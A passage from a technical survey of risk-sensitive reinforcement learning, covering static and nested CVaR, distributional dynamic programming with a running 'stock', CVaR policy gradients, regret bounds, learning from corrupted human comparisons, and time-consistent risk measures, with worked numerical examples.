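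The rule is backward induction with CVaR in place of the mean, so it can return the wrong policy even if every distribution is exact. Moghimi and Ku credit Lim and Malik (2022) with the further point that it need not optimise the nested version of CVaR either. A small change to the tree shows both failures. At the start, the person can now quit and receive 30, or go on to the chance event, which pays 100 or leads to D with equal probability. Option A at D now pays 20 or 60 with equal probability, and B still pays 100 with probability 0.6. At level 0.4, the three plans have these values:

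| Plan | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | 30 | 30 |
| Go on, then A | 35 | 20 |
| Go on, then B | 50 | 0 |

At D, the agent compares a CVaR of 20 for A with 0 for B and picks A. At the start, it considers the whole distribution that results from continuing and then choosing A. This has a CVaR of 35, so the agent continues. The resulting plan is optimal under neither the static nor the nested objective, because the agent ignores the rest of the tree when it chooses at D, as under the nested objective, but values the first action by the static CVaR.

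Marthe and colleagues note that such agents sometimes learn faster or reach a higher mean return than ordinary ones. This may be because the distorted choice changes which actions the agent explores. These gains may justify using the rule in training, but they don't make the final policy optimal for CVaR.

In Lim and Malik's correction, the agent starts with a threshold, keeps a running total of what it has earned, and picks the action with the smallest mean shortfall. In the example, the best threshold is 100. At D, A has a mean shortfall of 60 and B has 40, so the agent chooses B. At the start, quitting has a mean shortfall of 70 and going on has 20, so the agent goes on and obtains the best static CVaR, 50.

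Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that this method uses the running total to select actions but stores only one return distribution per state and action, which can be too little. In the earlier variant where the person earns 0 or 60 before reaching D, the best plan is to gamble after earning 0 and play safe after earning 60. So no single distribution describes what happens from D onwards, and an agent that has another decision to make just before D could misjudge that decision.

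### Distributional dynamic programming with a stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues store a separate distribution for each combination of state and running total. They call the running total the stock, and it includes a starting offset that the planner can choose. Writing y for the stock, a reward r changes it to

y′ = (y + r)/γ.

This is the rescaled threshold from the CVaR method with its sign reversed, so a stock of −100 means that the person still needs 100. The sum of stock and future return changes only by a factor of γ from one step to the next:

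y + G(s) = γ · (y′ + G(s′)).

For each state and stock, the algorithm computes the distribution of stock plus return under each action, then keeps the distribution with the highest objective value. Over a finite horizon, this finds an optimal policy under the two conditions given earlier: mixing distributions must preserve their ranking ("indifference to mixtures"), and so must multiplying all outcomes by γ (indifference to the discount).

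Together these properties are equivalent to monotonicity, meaning that improving the continuation at every next state never makes the current state worse. A backward step mixes the next states and multiplies the totals by γ, and each property keeps one of these operations from reversing the ranking. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if either property fails, there is an MDP in which an agent that knows the optimal return distributions can still choose a suboptimal action.

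Node D shows this for mixtures. For the discount, suppose the objective is the probability that stock plus return exceeds 1, with γ = 0.5. At the next step, a certain 1.5 is better than an even chance of 3 or nothing. Discounted to the current step, the certain amount is worth only 0.75, which is below the threshold, while the gamble yields 1.5 half the time. The planner can fix this by lowering the starting stock by 1 and maximising the probability that the sum exceeds zero, because multiplying by γ never changes a number's sign.

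With an infinite horizon and discounting, the guarantee also requires Lipschitz continuity, with constant L. After n rounds, the computed value then falls short of the optimum by at most L · γⁿ times the initial error, which is the largest distance between the starting guess and any policy's return distributions. With L = 1, γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 10, the shortfall is at most about 0.05 after 50 rounds.

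Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures. It is also indifferent to the discount if f(γx) = κf(x) + (1 − κ)f(0) for some constant κ, and Lipschitz continuous if the slope of f is bounded. This gives the following results:

| Utility of stock plus return | Use | Finite horizon | Infinite horizon with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | mean | yes | yes |
| min(x, 0) | CVaR | yes | yes |
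| −\|x\| | reaching an exact return | yes | yes |
| −x² | the same, with squared errors | yes | no guarantee |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | beating a target | yes | can fail |
| 1 if x > 1, otherwise 0 | beating a target by a margin | only without discounting | no guarantee |

The failure in the fifth row is a kind of procrastination. An agent with a stock of zero can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and face the same choice again. The discounted return is positive after any finite delay, so waiting one more step never lowers the objective. The algorithm can then select waiting at every step, in which case the agent never collects the reward.

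### When the distribution is necessary

Ávila Pires and colleagues also show that many of these problems do not require distributions. If an expected utility meets the conditions above, an ordinary agent that sees the stock can maximise its mean return with the reward

κf(y′) − f(y) + (1 − κ)f(0)

and discount factor κ. For CVaR, where f(x) = min(x, 0) and κ = γ, this is the same reward that Muni and colleagues derived as the reduction in the shortfall. The conversion also covers a model of animal behaviour in which an animal tries to keep quantities such as food and water near a set point. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had designed a reward for that model by hand in 2011, and the formula gives the same one.

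No reward of this kind exists for an objective that isn't an expected utility, so the few such objectives that the method can optimise over a finite horizon require distributions. It is still unknown whether the method can optimise any of them over an infinite horizon with discounting, because the proof that rules this out assumes Lipschitz continuity.

Lipschitz continuity alone is not enough, because a Lipschitz objective can still violate indifference to mixtures. Suppose the aim is to make the return distribution as close as possible to a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. This objective is Lipschitz. A certain return of 0 and a certain return of 1 are both at distance ½ from the target, but an even mixture of the two matches it exactly, so the mixture scores better than either one.

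Stored distributions are useful even where a designed reward would work. A planner can evaluate one policy under many objectives without further learning. She can also combine several policies, perhaps trained for different objectives, to pursue a new one. At each state and stock, she follows the policy whose distribution scores best under the new objective. If that objective meets the conditions, the combined policy is at least as good as each original policy.

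### CVaR through the starting stock

CVaR violates indifference to mixtures, but the threshold formula reduces it to expected utilities. A threshold of b becomes a starting stock y₀ = −b, and the inner problem is to maximise the mean of min(y₀ + G, 0), where G is the return. The planner then searches over y₀ as before. Ávila Pires and colleagues can start from any set of distributions with bounded means, whereas Bäuerle and Ott's version had to start from functions with a particular shape. Even an initial guess that every future return is zero works, because the shortfall then comes from the stock.

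They state that the total loss in CVaR is at most 4ε if the inner problem is solved to within ε and the grid of stocks has spacing ε. But the threshold formula divides the mean shortfall by α, and the bound omits the resulting factor of 1/α. Suppose one policy loses 20ε with probability 0.05 and another loses nothing. Their mean shortfalls differ by at most ε, but their CVaRs at level 0.05 differ by 20ε. To reach a given accuracy in CVaR, the planner therefore has to solve the inner problem more accurately as α falls.

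Ávila Pires and colleagues treat the mean of the best fraction α of outcomes in a similar way. This objective suits a search for scientific discoveries, where failed attempts do little harm. The formula is now a minimum over y₀. It gives the optimal value, but a policy computed from it may not achieve that value. For example, when α = 0.4, a certain 40 has a value of 40 and a 0.2 chance of 100 has a value of 50, but choosing the gamble with probability 0.75 and the certain 40 otherwise gives 62.5. At the best starting stock, −25, the two actions tie, so the algorithm may always pick one of them instead of mixing them.

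### Experiments on small maps and in Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues built these ideas into an agent called DηN. It extends QR-DQN, a neural network that learns quantiles of the return, by adding the stock as an input. It chooses the action that maximises the mean utility of stock plus return.

They first tested the agent on 4 × 4 grids. In one task, it had to combine rewards of 2 and −1 to produce a requested return, which was encoded in the starting stock. Over 30 training runs, the average error was between 0.00 and 0.15 for requests from −8 to 7. In another task, with γ = ½, the agent produced returns of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and less by waiting the right number of steps before collecting its reward.

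In the CVaR test, a safe exit gave a reward of 1. A second exit gave a reward of 3, but the squares around it carried a penalty of 2 with probability one half. A single trained agent headed for the safe exit at low levels of α and used the risky one more often as α rose. However, the safe exit offers little protection, because an agent that incurs the penalty on the risky route still receives 3 − 2 = 1, apart from a small effect of discounting.

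The agent sometimes got a return of zero, which is poor at any level of α. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the learned distributions, which can make all actions appear equally good. The agent then moves at random, while repeated division by γ makes a negative stock more negative, until no future reward could offset it.

Another test showed a similar sensitivity. The agent had to finish quickly and was penalized if its total reward fell below a floor. Raising the penalty weight from 50 to 500 should barely affect the best policy, but with a floor of zero, it lengthened the average episode from 5.9 steps to 12.1, although five steps were enough.

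In the video game Pong, a player gains a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one when she misses it herself. Agents normally learn to win by as much as possible, but DηN had to achieve a requested score difference, discounted with γ = 0.997. Twelve training runs gave these averages:

| Requested return | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
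| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent succeeded only after Ávila Pires and colleagues started editing the stocks in its stored experience. The ball's movement doesn't depend on the stock, so they could replace the recorded stock with a random one and recompute what followed. They suspect the agent failed at 4 because it had too few examples of high scores. They also cut each game from thirty minutes to 25 seconds, because by then a point changes the discounted return by only about 0.32.

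### Other ways of discounting

The stock formula rescales amounts by the same factor γ at every step. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the factor is instead ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second and ¾ at the third. The agent's policy must therefore depend on the time as well as the stock, which is why Moghimi, Coache and Ku's 2026 method for general discounting includes the time in the state.

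With ordinary discounting, the agent can instead track the current discount factor separately, as Bäuerle and Rieder do. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that this may remove the need for indifference to the discount.

### Agents for spectral risk measures

Moghimi and Ku use this larger state, which includes the running total and the discount factor, to optimise static spectral risk measures. As described earlier, their agents alternate between deriving the matching utility function from the learned return distribution at the initial state and training the policy to maximise expected utility under that function.

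Moghimi and Ku adapt two standard algorithms, TD3 for agents that collect their own experience and TD3BC for agents that learn offline from a fixed dataset. The baselines include agents that maximise the mean return, as well as DSAC, ORAAC and CODAC, which reapply a risk measure at every state.

Moghimi and Ku made the most direct comparison, in a trading task where an asset's price fluctuates around a long-term average. They trained the same TD3 algorithm with a static spectral measure and with the rule that applies the measure at each state. The version that applied it at each state was more cautious and had a lower mean return. Their static CVaR agent matched DSAC's CVaR at level 0.2 and had a higher mean return.

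A second financial test used daily prices from 2005 to 2024 for a US stock fund, a gold-tracking fund, and cash. The agents learned offline from the first 80% of the period, then managed three-month portfolios in the remaining 20%. Scores were scaled so that 100 equals an expert policy's average return. The ordinary TD3BC agent had a mean score of 100.0 and a CVaR (at level 0.2) of 0.8. With a weight of 0.2 on the mean and 0.8 on CVaR, the mean fell to 84.5 and CVaR rose to 30.7. Training on CVaR alone gave a CVaR of 33.2, but its standard deviation across runs was 40.6.

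The other tests simulated HIV treatment, in which the agent sets the doses of two drugs over 1,000 days, and three walking or running robots with random penalties for speed or poor balance. The objective was a mixture of the mean and CVaR. These are the average CVaR scores over five runs, at level 0.1 for HIV and 0.2 for the robots:

| Task | Static risk measure | Same algorithm, mean only | Best agent with a risk measure at each state |
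|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 93.3 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
| Hopper | 99.1 | 95.3 | 46.6 |
| Walker2D | 93.6 | 67.0 | 27.3 |
| HIV, offline | 43.7 | 37.3 | 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah, offline | 38.6 | 43.2 | 19.2 |
| Hopper, offline | 43.4 | 56.6 | 27.4 |
| Walker2D, offline | 81.9 | 69.8 | 6.5 |

The static agents beat the agents in the last column on every task, but so did the same algorithms when they maximised only the mean. Much of the advantage therefore comes from TD3 and TD3BC themselves, as Moghimi and Ku partly acknowledge for the offline robot tasks. In the more informative comparison, with the middle column, the static objective raised CVaR on five of the seven tasks and lowered it on two, both offline.

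Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the lower quantiles cause such losses. CVaR depends only on these quantiles, but few of the recorded returns fall there, and an offline agent cannot collect more data.

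## How much data does learning these policies take?

An agent that learns from experience does not know the transition probabilities, so it needs many runs to learn about rare bad outcomes. At α = 0.05, only about 20 runs in a batch of 400 fall in the tail that CVaR measures.

### The gradient of CVaR

Policy-gradient methods use a policy whose action probabilities depend on adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. They repeatedly change θ in the direction that most improves the objective. For any function f of the return X,

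∇E[f(X)] = E[ f(X) · Z ], with Z = Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum covers all actions in the run. The formula holds because a run's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging f(X) · Z over its runs.

For CVaR, f comes from the threshold formula. The best threshold is the α-quantile q, where a small change in the threshold has no first-order effect on the value. The agent can therefore hold q fixed while it differentiates, which gives

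∇CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) · E[ min(X − q, 0) · Z ].

Aviv Tamar and colleagues published an estimator of this kind in 2015. It weights each run below the quantile in proportion to its shortfall and gives all other runs zero weight.

For example, in the tree with node D, suppose the agent chooses B with probability θ and the level is 0.4. When θ is below 1/3, the quantile is 40, so the formula ignores all runs that return 40 or 100, including B's successes. Only B's failures remain, and they push θ down. CVaR is then 40 − 20θ, and the agent settles on A, with a CVaR of 40. When θ is above 1/3, the quantile is 100 and CVaR is 25 + 25θ, so the agent settles on B, with a CVaR of 50. An agent that starts at θ = 0.2 and follows the exact gradient in small steps therefore settles on A, even though B is better.

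### Discarded runs and blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows that discarding the runs outside the tail makes learning take about 1/α times as much data as maximising the mean. If the agent could sample directly from the tail, the variance of its gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its usual value.

More data doesn't always help, because the gradient can vanish. Suppose a fraction β of runs share the same worst return, and β is greater than α. The quantile then equals that return, no run falls below it, and the gradient is zero. The agent can make progress only if a batch happens to contain unusually few of these bad runs. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, over n training steps with N runs each, the probability of this is at most

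n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability is below one in ten million even after a million steps. They call this "blindness to success".

They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 at the target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and is the best plan for CVaR at 0.05. During training, the standard CVaR agent took the long path in up to half of its runs, but none of these runs was among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst runs all returned −32 without reaching the guard or the target, so the agent learned nothing from them.

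Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first starts training at level 1, which is the ordinary mean, and lowers the level to α over the first 80% of training. The second learns which conditions are dangerous and generates them more often, for example by posting a guard in more runs, then reweights the runs to correct for the change. In the maze, the agent learned the long path when both were used. Gradual lowering alone led it to the short path, and with only the extra dangerous runs it failed to learn from its successes.

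In a driving simulation, the agent had to follow an erratic car for 30 seconds, and that car braked hard in about 4% of runs. At α = 0.01, the combined method lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines. The standard CVaR agent had a worse CVaR than an agent trained only on the mean.

These remedies require some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. The schedule for lowering the level is a heuristic, with no proof that it leads to the best policy.

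### Gradients for quantiles and rank-dependent utility

If F(q; θ) is the probability of a return no higher than q, the α-quantile satisfies F(q; θ) = α. Differentiating this equation gives

∇q = −∇F(q; θ) / f(q; θ),

where f is the density of returns at q. Jiang, Peng and Hu (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the density is a positive number, so dropping it leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged. After each run, their algorithm raises its estimate of q slightly if the return was higher, and lowers it otherwise. The sizes of these steps balance when a fraction α of returns falls below the estimate. The algorithm also makes the actions in runs below q less likely. It changes the policy more slowly than the estimate, so that the estimate can keep up.

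RDU with linear utility is a weighted average of quantiles, so its gradient is a weighted average of quantile gradients. The densities at the quantiles now matter, because they differ from one quantile to another. In *Distortion Risk Measure-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2024) estimate each density from the returns that fall near the quantile. Their algorithm updates the quantile gradients fastest, then the quantiles, and the policy most slowly. With 100 quantiles and 10,000 policy parameters, it stores a million gradient entries. The weighting function is also worth checking, because the one they list for CVaR gives the mean of the best fraction 1 − α when applied to rewards.

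Both methods assume that returns have a smooth distribution, which rules out the tree with node D. For a smooth φ, another form of the gradient avoids densities:

∇RDU(X) = E[ g(X) · Z ], where g has slope φ′(P(X ≥ x)) at x.

This g is the same matching utility function from spectral risk measures, and the agent has to recompute it as the policy changes. In the tree with φ(p) = p², B scores higher than A under the g that matches the plan with A, so θ rises even if the agent starts by always choosing A. RDU then increases steadily from 55 to 64, and the agent finds the best plan from any starting point. Jiang and colleagues mention an equivalent form but avoid it because it requires integrating over a range of returns chosen in advance.

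### Prospect theory and a traffic experiment

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the prospect-theory value of a policy by sorting the observed returns and weighting each by its rank. If the weighting functions have a bounded slope, estimating this value to within ε takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε², as it does for a mean. But the usual inverse-S functions become infinitely steep near 0 and 1. With the common parameter value of 0.61, the bound on the number of runs is proportional to 1/ε^3.3, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the bound by about 1,900 instead of 100.

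To improve the policy, Prashanth and colleagues shift all its parameters at once by a small amount δ, each up or down at random. They simulate the policy with these shifts and with the opposite shifts, then divide the difference in estimated value by 2δ and the sign of each shift. This takes two batches of runs per step, however many parameters the policy has. But the value estimates are biased, and dividing by a shrinking δ magnifies the bias, so the batches must grow. With their schedule for δ and a parameter of 0.61, the batch size at step n must grow faster than n^0.33, or about tenfold over the first thousand steps.

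They tested the method on simulated traffic lights. The controller observed the queue in each lane, the time since each light had turned red, and the delays on each route, and chose which lights to turn green. The reference point was the delay under lights with fixed timings, so a shorter delay was a gain and a longer one a loss. Losses counted 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size. Each route's score came from applying the weighting functions to the distribution of its drivers' delays, and the overall score was the average of the route scores, weighted by each route's share of traffic.

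Prashanth and colleagues trained three controllers: one on average delay, one on gains and losses without probability weighting, and one on the full prospect-theory value. Each had 200 training steps, with two simulations of length 500 per step. They then tested each controller in 100 new simulations of length 1,000. The prospect-theory controller scored highest, followed by the gains-and-losses controller and then the average-delay controller. The fixed timings scored −46.14.

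This ranking is expected, because only the first controller had trained on the objective used in the test. It shows that the gradient method can improve that objective in a simulation. No drivers took part, so the test does not show whether real drivers would prefer the result.

Shifting all parameters at random works less well for large policies. Jiang and colleagues, working on quantiles, found that such methods could not train neural networks. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses policy gradients for the cumulative prospect theory objective.

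### What the gradient methods guarantee

Under their technical conditions, these methods typically converge to a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters improves the objective. This may be a local optimum, like plan A in the tree. For quantiles, Jiang and colleagues prove convergence to the global optimum, but only by assuming that the objective is "strictly convex", although a maximisation problem needs it to be concave. There is no reason to expect the objective to be either when using a neural network.

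The guarantee also covers only policies that the chosen class can represent. In the variant where the person earns 0 or 60 before reaching D, the best plan has a CVaR of 50 at level 0.4, but a policy that doesn't use the running total reaches at most 40, even if it randomises and however much data it is trained on. Han and colleagues therefore give the running total to both the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates their value.

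### Regret bounds for static CVaR

For small problems, there are theoretical limits on how fast any algorithm can learn. The usual measure is regret, which is the best achievable CVaR minus the CVaR of the agent's policy in each run, added up over all K runs. If total regret grows like √K, the average gap per run shrinks like 1/√K.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove a lower bound for problems with S states, A actions and returns between 0 and 1. For α below ½ and enough runs, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

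(1/(24e)) · √( S(A − 1)K / α )

on some problem. The proof uses pairs of lotteries that are hard to tell apart. One pays 1 with probability 1 − α, so its CVaR is 0. The other pays 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, so its CVaR is ε/α. At α = 0.05, a CVaR gap of 0.1 means telling a success rate of 95% from one of 95.5%, which takes roughly 2,000 trials. A gap of 0.1 between two means near one half takes roughly 100 trials or fewer.

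Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, comes close to this limit. It estimates the transition probabilities from past runs and applies backward induction to the state and remaining threshold. At each step it subtracts a bonus from the estimated shortfall that is larger for actions it has rarely tried. This makes unfamiliar actions look better than they may be, so the agent tries them. The reward distribution is known, so the algorithm can calculate how the threshold changes and needs to explore only the original states.

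Wang and colleagues proved that regret grows no faster than √(SAK)/α, apart from logarithms and smaller terms. They proved the better rate of √(SAK/α) only when returns have a continuous distribution whose density never gets too close to zero. Without that condition, the agent may be unable to identify the quantile, and Wang and colleagues left open whether the better rate still holds.

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proves that it does, for the same algorithm. The regret depends on the variance of the shortfall at the threshold b that the agent selects. The agent selects b to maximize b − shortfall/α, which is zero when b is zero, so its value at the selected threshold is at least zero. The estimated mean shortfall is therefore at most αb, which is at most α. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no greater than its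 mean, and so is at most α plus the estimation error. The argument doesn't require b to be close to the true quantile.

The leading terms imply the following costs:

| Result | Returns covered | Leading term | Increase in runs for the same average regret, α = 0.05 against α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first bound | all | √(SAK)/α | 400 times |
| Wang and colleagues, second bound | continuous, density bounded below | √(SAK/α) | 20 times |
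| Chen | all | √(SAK/α) | 20 times |

The number of steps, H, does not appear in the leading terms because the total return is at most 1. If the reward at each step could be as high as 1, the return could reach H, and the regret would be up to H times larger. H also appears in the smaller terms, which can dominate for many runs. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, Chen's condition for the leading term to dominate requires about 1.6 billion runs, even ignoring constants and logarithms. With the printed constants and 95% confidence, the bound does not fall below the trivial limit of K until about 3 trillion runs. An agent may learn much faster, but these theorems do not guarantee it.

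Using a grid of thresholds with spacing η can add as much as KHη/α to the regret. Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/√K, but in the same example this makes the added term 200√K, ten times the leading term of 20√K. Keeping this term small therefore requires a finer grid, which takes more computation.

Wang and colleagues suggest using a uniform mixture of the past policies to get one good final policy. Randomising can lower CVaR, so the agent should draw one past policy at random and keep it, rather than draw again before every run.

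### Exponential cost for the entropic measure

The entropic risk measure is easy to optimise when the model is known, but it can be much harder to optimise from samples. Suppose a lottery pays nothing with probability p and R otherwise. If p = exp(−βR), the lottery's entropic value is about 0.69/β lower than that of a sure R. An agent needs about exp(βR) trials to see the zero payoff once, and until then it cannot distinguish the lottery from a sure R.

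With R = 100 and β = 0.1, the bad outcome lowers the value from 100 to about 93, and seeing it takes about 22,000 trials. Doubling β to 0.2 raises the number of trials to about 485 million. If each of H steps can give a reward of up to 1, then R = H, so the number of trials needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. CVaR avoids this because an outcome with probability p can lower CVaR by at most pR/α, which is negligible when p is far below α. Wang and colleagues attribute regret lower bounds for the entropic measure to Fei and colleagues (2020) and Liang and Luo (2022).

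### Learning CVaR from human comparisons

Sometimes the agent cannot observe rewards and must infer them from human judgements, some of which may be false. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies static CVaR in this setting. After each run, a person says whether it was better or worse than a fixed reference run. An adversary sees each answer and may reverse up to C of the answers over K runs.

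Ni and Lai assume that total reward is a weighted sum of d known features, whose weights the agent must learn. They also assume that the probability that the person prefers a run rises with its reward advantage according to a known formula, with a slope of at least κ. The agent receives α and an upper limit on C in advance, so it uses the comparisons to learn the rewards, not the person's attitude to risk.

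The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when it involves features about which the agent is still uncertain, because a false answer would do the most damage there. This caps the influence of each reversal. The agent then considers all reward weights consistent with the data and plans for the most favourable ones. With known transition probabilities, Ni and Lai prove that, apart from logarithms and smaller terms, regret grows no faster than

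(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα).

The first term accounts for learning from noisy but uncorrupted answers, and the second accounts for corruption. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20. The second term grows faster because CVaR can multiply an error in a single bad run by up to 1/α, while the weights over all runs average one.

The factor 1/κ can be large. Under the common logistic formula, κ is about 0.2 if rewards differ from the reference by at most 1, but about 0.007 if they can differ by up to 5. When the difference is close to 5, answers are almost unanimous, so they carry little information about its exact size.

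If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains a term of order (H/α)(SA + S√(AK)). Ni and Lai justify the factor 1/α by noting that an error of ε in the probability of a bad outcome can change CVaR by ε/α. But this argument does not show that the factor is unavoidable, because an agent can estimate small probabilities more precisely than large ones. Chen's bound relies on this greater precision when rewards are known.

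The experiments used simulated answers in a two-step problem with nine options, α = 0.2 and 6,000 runs. With 20 reversals and known transitions, average total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack. The same method without the weighting had regret between 5,367 and 5,505. With unknown transitions, regret was 3,559 to 3,630 with the weighting and 5,943 to 6,026 without it. A third method, which ignored the possibility of corruption, sometimes had lower regret than both because it explored a smaller set of possible rewards. But with 80 reversals and known transitions, that set failed to retain the true rewards in every trial.

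## Can a redefined objective restore backward induction?

A planner can keep ordinary backward induction if she changes her objective. A nested objective, for example, is defined by the backward calculation itself. The optimal plan then takes little computation to find and she never wants to revise it, but it may do badly under the static objective she started with.

### The nested Bellman equation

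Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, worked out the theory for MDPs. A one-step risk measure ρ assesses the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For rewards, the equation is

V(s, t) = max over a of ρ[ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, t+1) ],

where the next state s′ has probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and V is zero at the end. If ρ is the mean, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

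The equation requires only that ρ be monotone, meaning that raising the value of a next state never lowers the result. The best action in a later state is then best regardless of the rest of the plan. CVaR, VaR and RDU are all monotone, so backward induction exactly optimises the nested version of each.

If ρ is CVaR, the planner sorts the possible next states from worst to best and averages the values of the worst fraction α. She does this as many times as she would take an ordinary average if the objective were the mean, and she needs no running total or search over thresholds. She needs more computation only if the one-step measure is itself hard to compute.

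With discounting and an infinite horizon, the update is a contraction if adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to ρ. Repeated updates then converge from any starting guess, and some optimal policy depends only on the original state. Ruszczyński also developed a policy iteration method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Evaluating a policy requires solving equations that are linear for the mean but have kinks for CVaR, because the unknown values determine which next states count as the worst. He solves the CVaR equations with a version of Newton's method and proves that it converges from any starting point. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) extends the theory to general state and action spaces and to unbounded costs.

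Jiang and Powell (2017), in *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, adapted the method to data and simulation. Their algorithm resembles Q-learning and covers VaR, CVaR and other measures that depend on finitely many quantiles. Each update relies on an imperfect estimate of the next state's value, so errors compound over time, but the estimates still converge under their assumptions. Because few samples fall in the tail, a companion procedure learns which random events matter most and samples them more often. Jiang and Powell tested both on bidding for energy storage. The basic algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state, which limits it to fairly small problems. (Their α is a confidence level, so 0.99 corresponds to α = 0.01 here.)

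### A consistent plan with a lower CVaR

In the tree with node D, backward induction optimises nested CVaR at level 0.4 by selecting A:

| Plan | Nested CVaR at 0.4 | Static CVaR at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A at D | 40 | 40 |
| B at D | 0 | 50 |

The person gives up 10 of static CVaR in exchange for time consistency. An objective is time consistent if a plan that is at least as good as another in every state at the next step is also at least as good now. Static CVaR is not time consistent, because the plan with A is as good as the other plan on the branch that pays 100 and better at D, yet worse at the start.

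*Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) shows that every time-consistent monetary risk measure is nested, meaning that it is a composition of one-step measures. Monetary risk measures are a broad class. A measure is monetary if it is monotone and adding a sure amount changes its value by that amount.

Consistency alone does not determine which one-step measures the planner should use. In *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, Shapiro and Pichler (2016) call the principle that a policy should not change at later stages "rather vague" because it leaves open the choice of objective at each stage.

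### How caution compounds

Suppose a person tosses a fair coin ten times, receives 1 for each head, and uses CVaR at level 0.5. The mean return is 5 and the static CVaR is 3.77. If each toss is a separate step, the worst half of every toss is a tail, so the nested value is 0. If she learns the results in batches, the value changes:

| Tosses per step | Number of steps | Nested CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
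| 10 | 1 | 3.77 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.13 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

When steps are independent, the nested value is the sum of the one-step values, so its distance below the mean grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under the static measure, good and bad steps partly cancel, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. With 100 tosses, the mean is 50 and the static CVaR is about 46, but the nested value with one toss per step is still 0.

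A nested value therefore depends on how chance events are divided among the stages, as well as on the distribution of the total return. The plan with B returns 100 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If a single chance event decided between the two amounts, the plan's nested CVaR at 0.4 would be 50 instead of 0. We therefore cannot tell from a nested CVaR of 0 how bad the worst 40% of a plan's final results are.

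Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, report that managers they spoke to expected nested measures to be "overly conservative". They often are, but the paper shows that nested CVaR can also be less cautious than static CVaR at the same level. In a simple case, a chance event leads with equal probability to a sure return of 0 or to an even chance of 0 or 90. The return is 0 with probability 0.75, so the static CVaR at level 0.75 is 0. Nested CVaR values the even chance of 90 at 30 and the whole plan at 10. To rule out the 90, the adversary in the reweighting formula has to double the probability of 0 at the second event. Static CVaR allows this, but nested CVaR lets the adversary raise a probability by a factor of at most 4/3 at each step.

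### Which consistent measures depend only on the distribution

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that almost no risk measure can be both consistent and a function of the return distribution. They consider monetary measures in a setting with unlimited steps and a new continuous random draw at each step. They require three further properties:

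- **Law invariance.** The value at the start depends only on the distribution of the return.
- **Time consistency.** Replacing the return by its value as seen from any later step leaves the value at the start unchanged.
- **Relevance.** Any loss that has a positive probability, with no compensating gain, makes the value negative.

Only the entropic measures satisfy all three. They include the mean, the risk-seeking versions and, as a limiting case, the worst possible return. Static CVaR at a level strictly between 0 and 1 is law invariant but not consistent. Nesting it makes it consistent, but it is then no longer law invariant. If doubling all returns must also double the value, only the mean and the worst case remain.

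The proof uses a small bet that combines a fair coin toss to win or lose ε with a sure payment (possibly negative) chosen to make a person indifferent to taking the bet. Law invariance and consistency imply that the same payment makes her indifferent at every later step, so she is also indifferent to a long series of these bets, even if she decides when to stop based on the results so far. For some exponential utility function, each bet also leaves expected utility unchanged. With a suitable stopping rule and small ε, the series can approximate any bounded return as closely as desired, so she must value that return at its entropic value.

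If adding a sure amount to the outcome need not raise the value by the same amount, Kupper and Schachermayer find that, given suitable continuity and monotonicity, the value must be the certainty equivalent of some expected utility. Marthe and colleagues reached a matching result by asking which objectives backward induction can optimise.

### Approximating static CVaR

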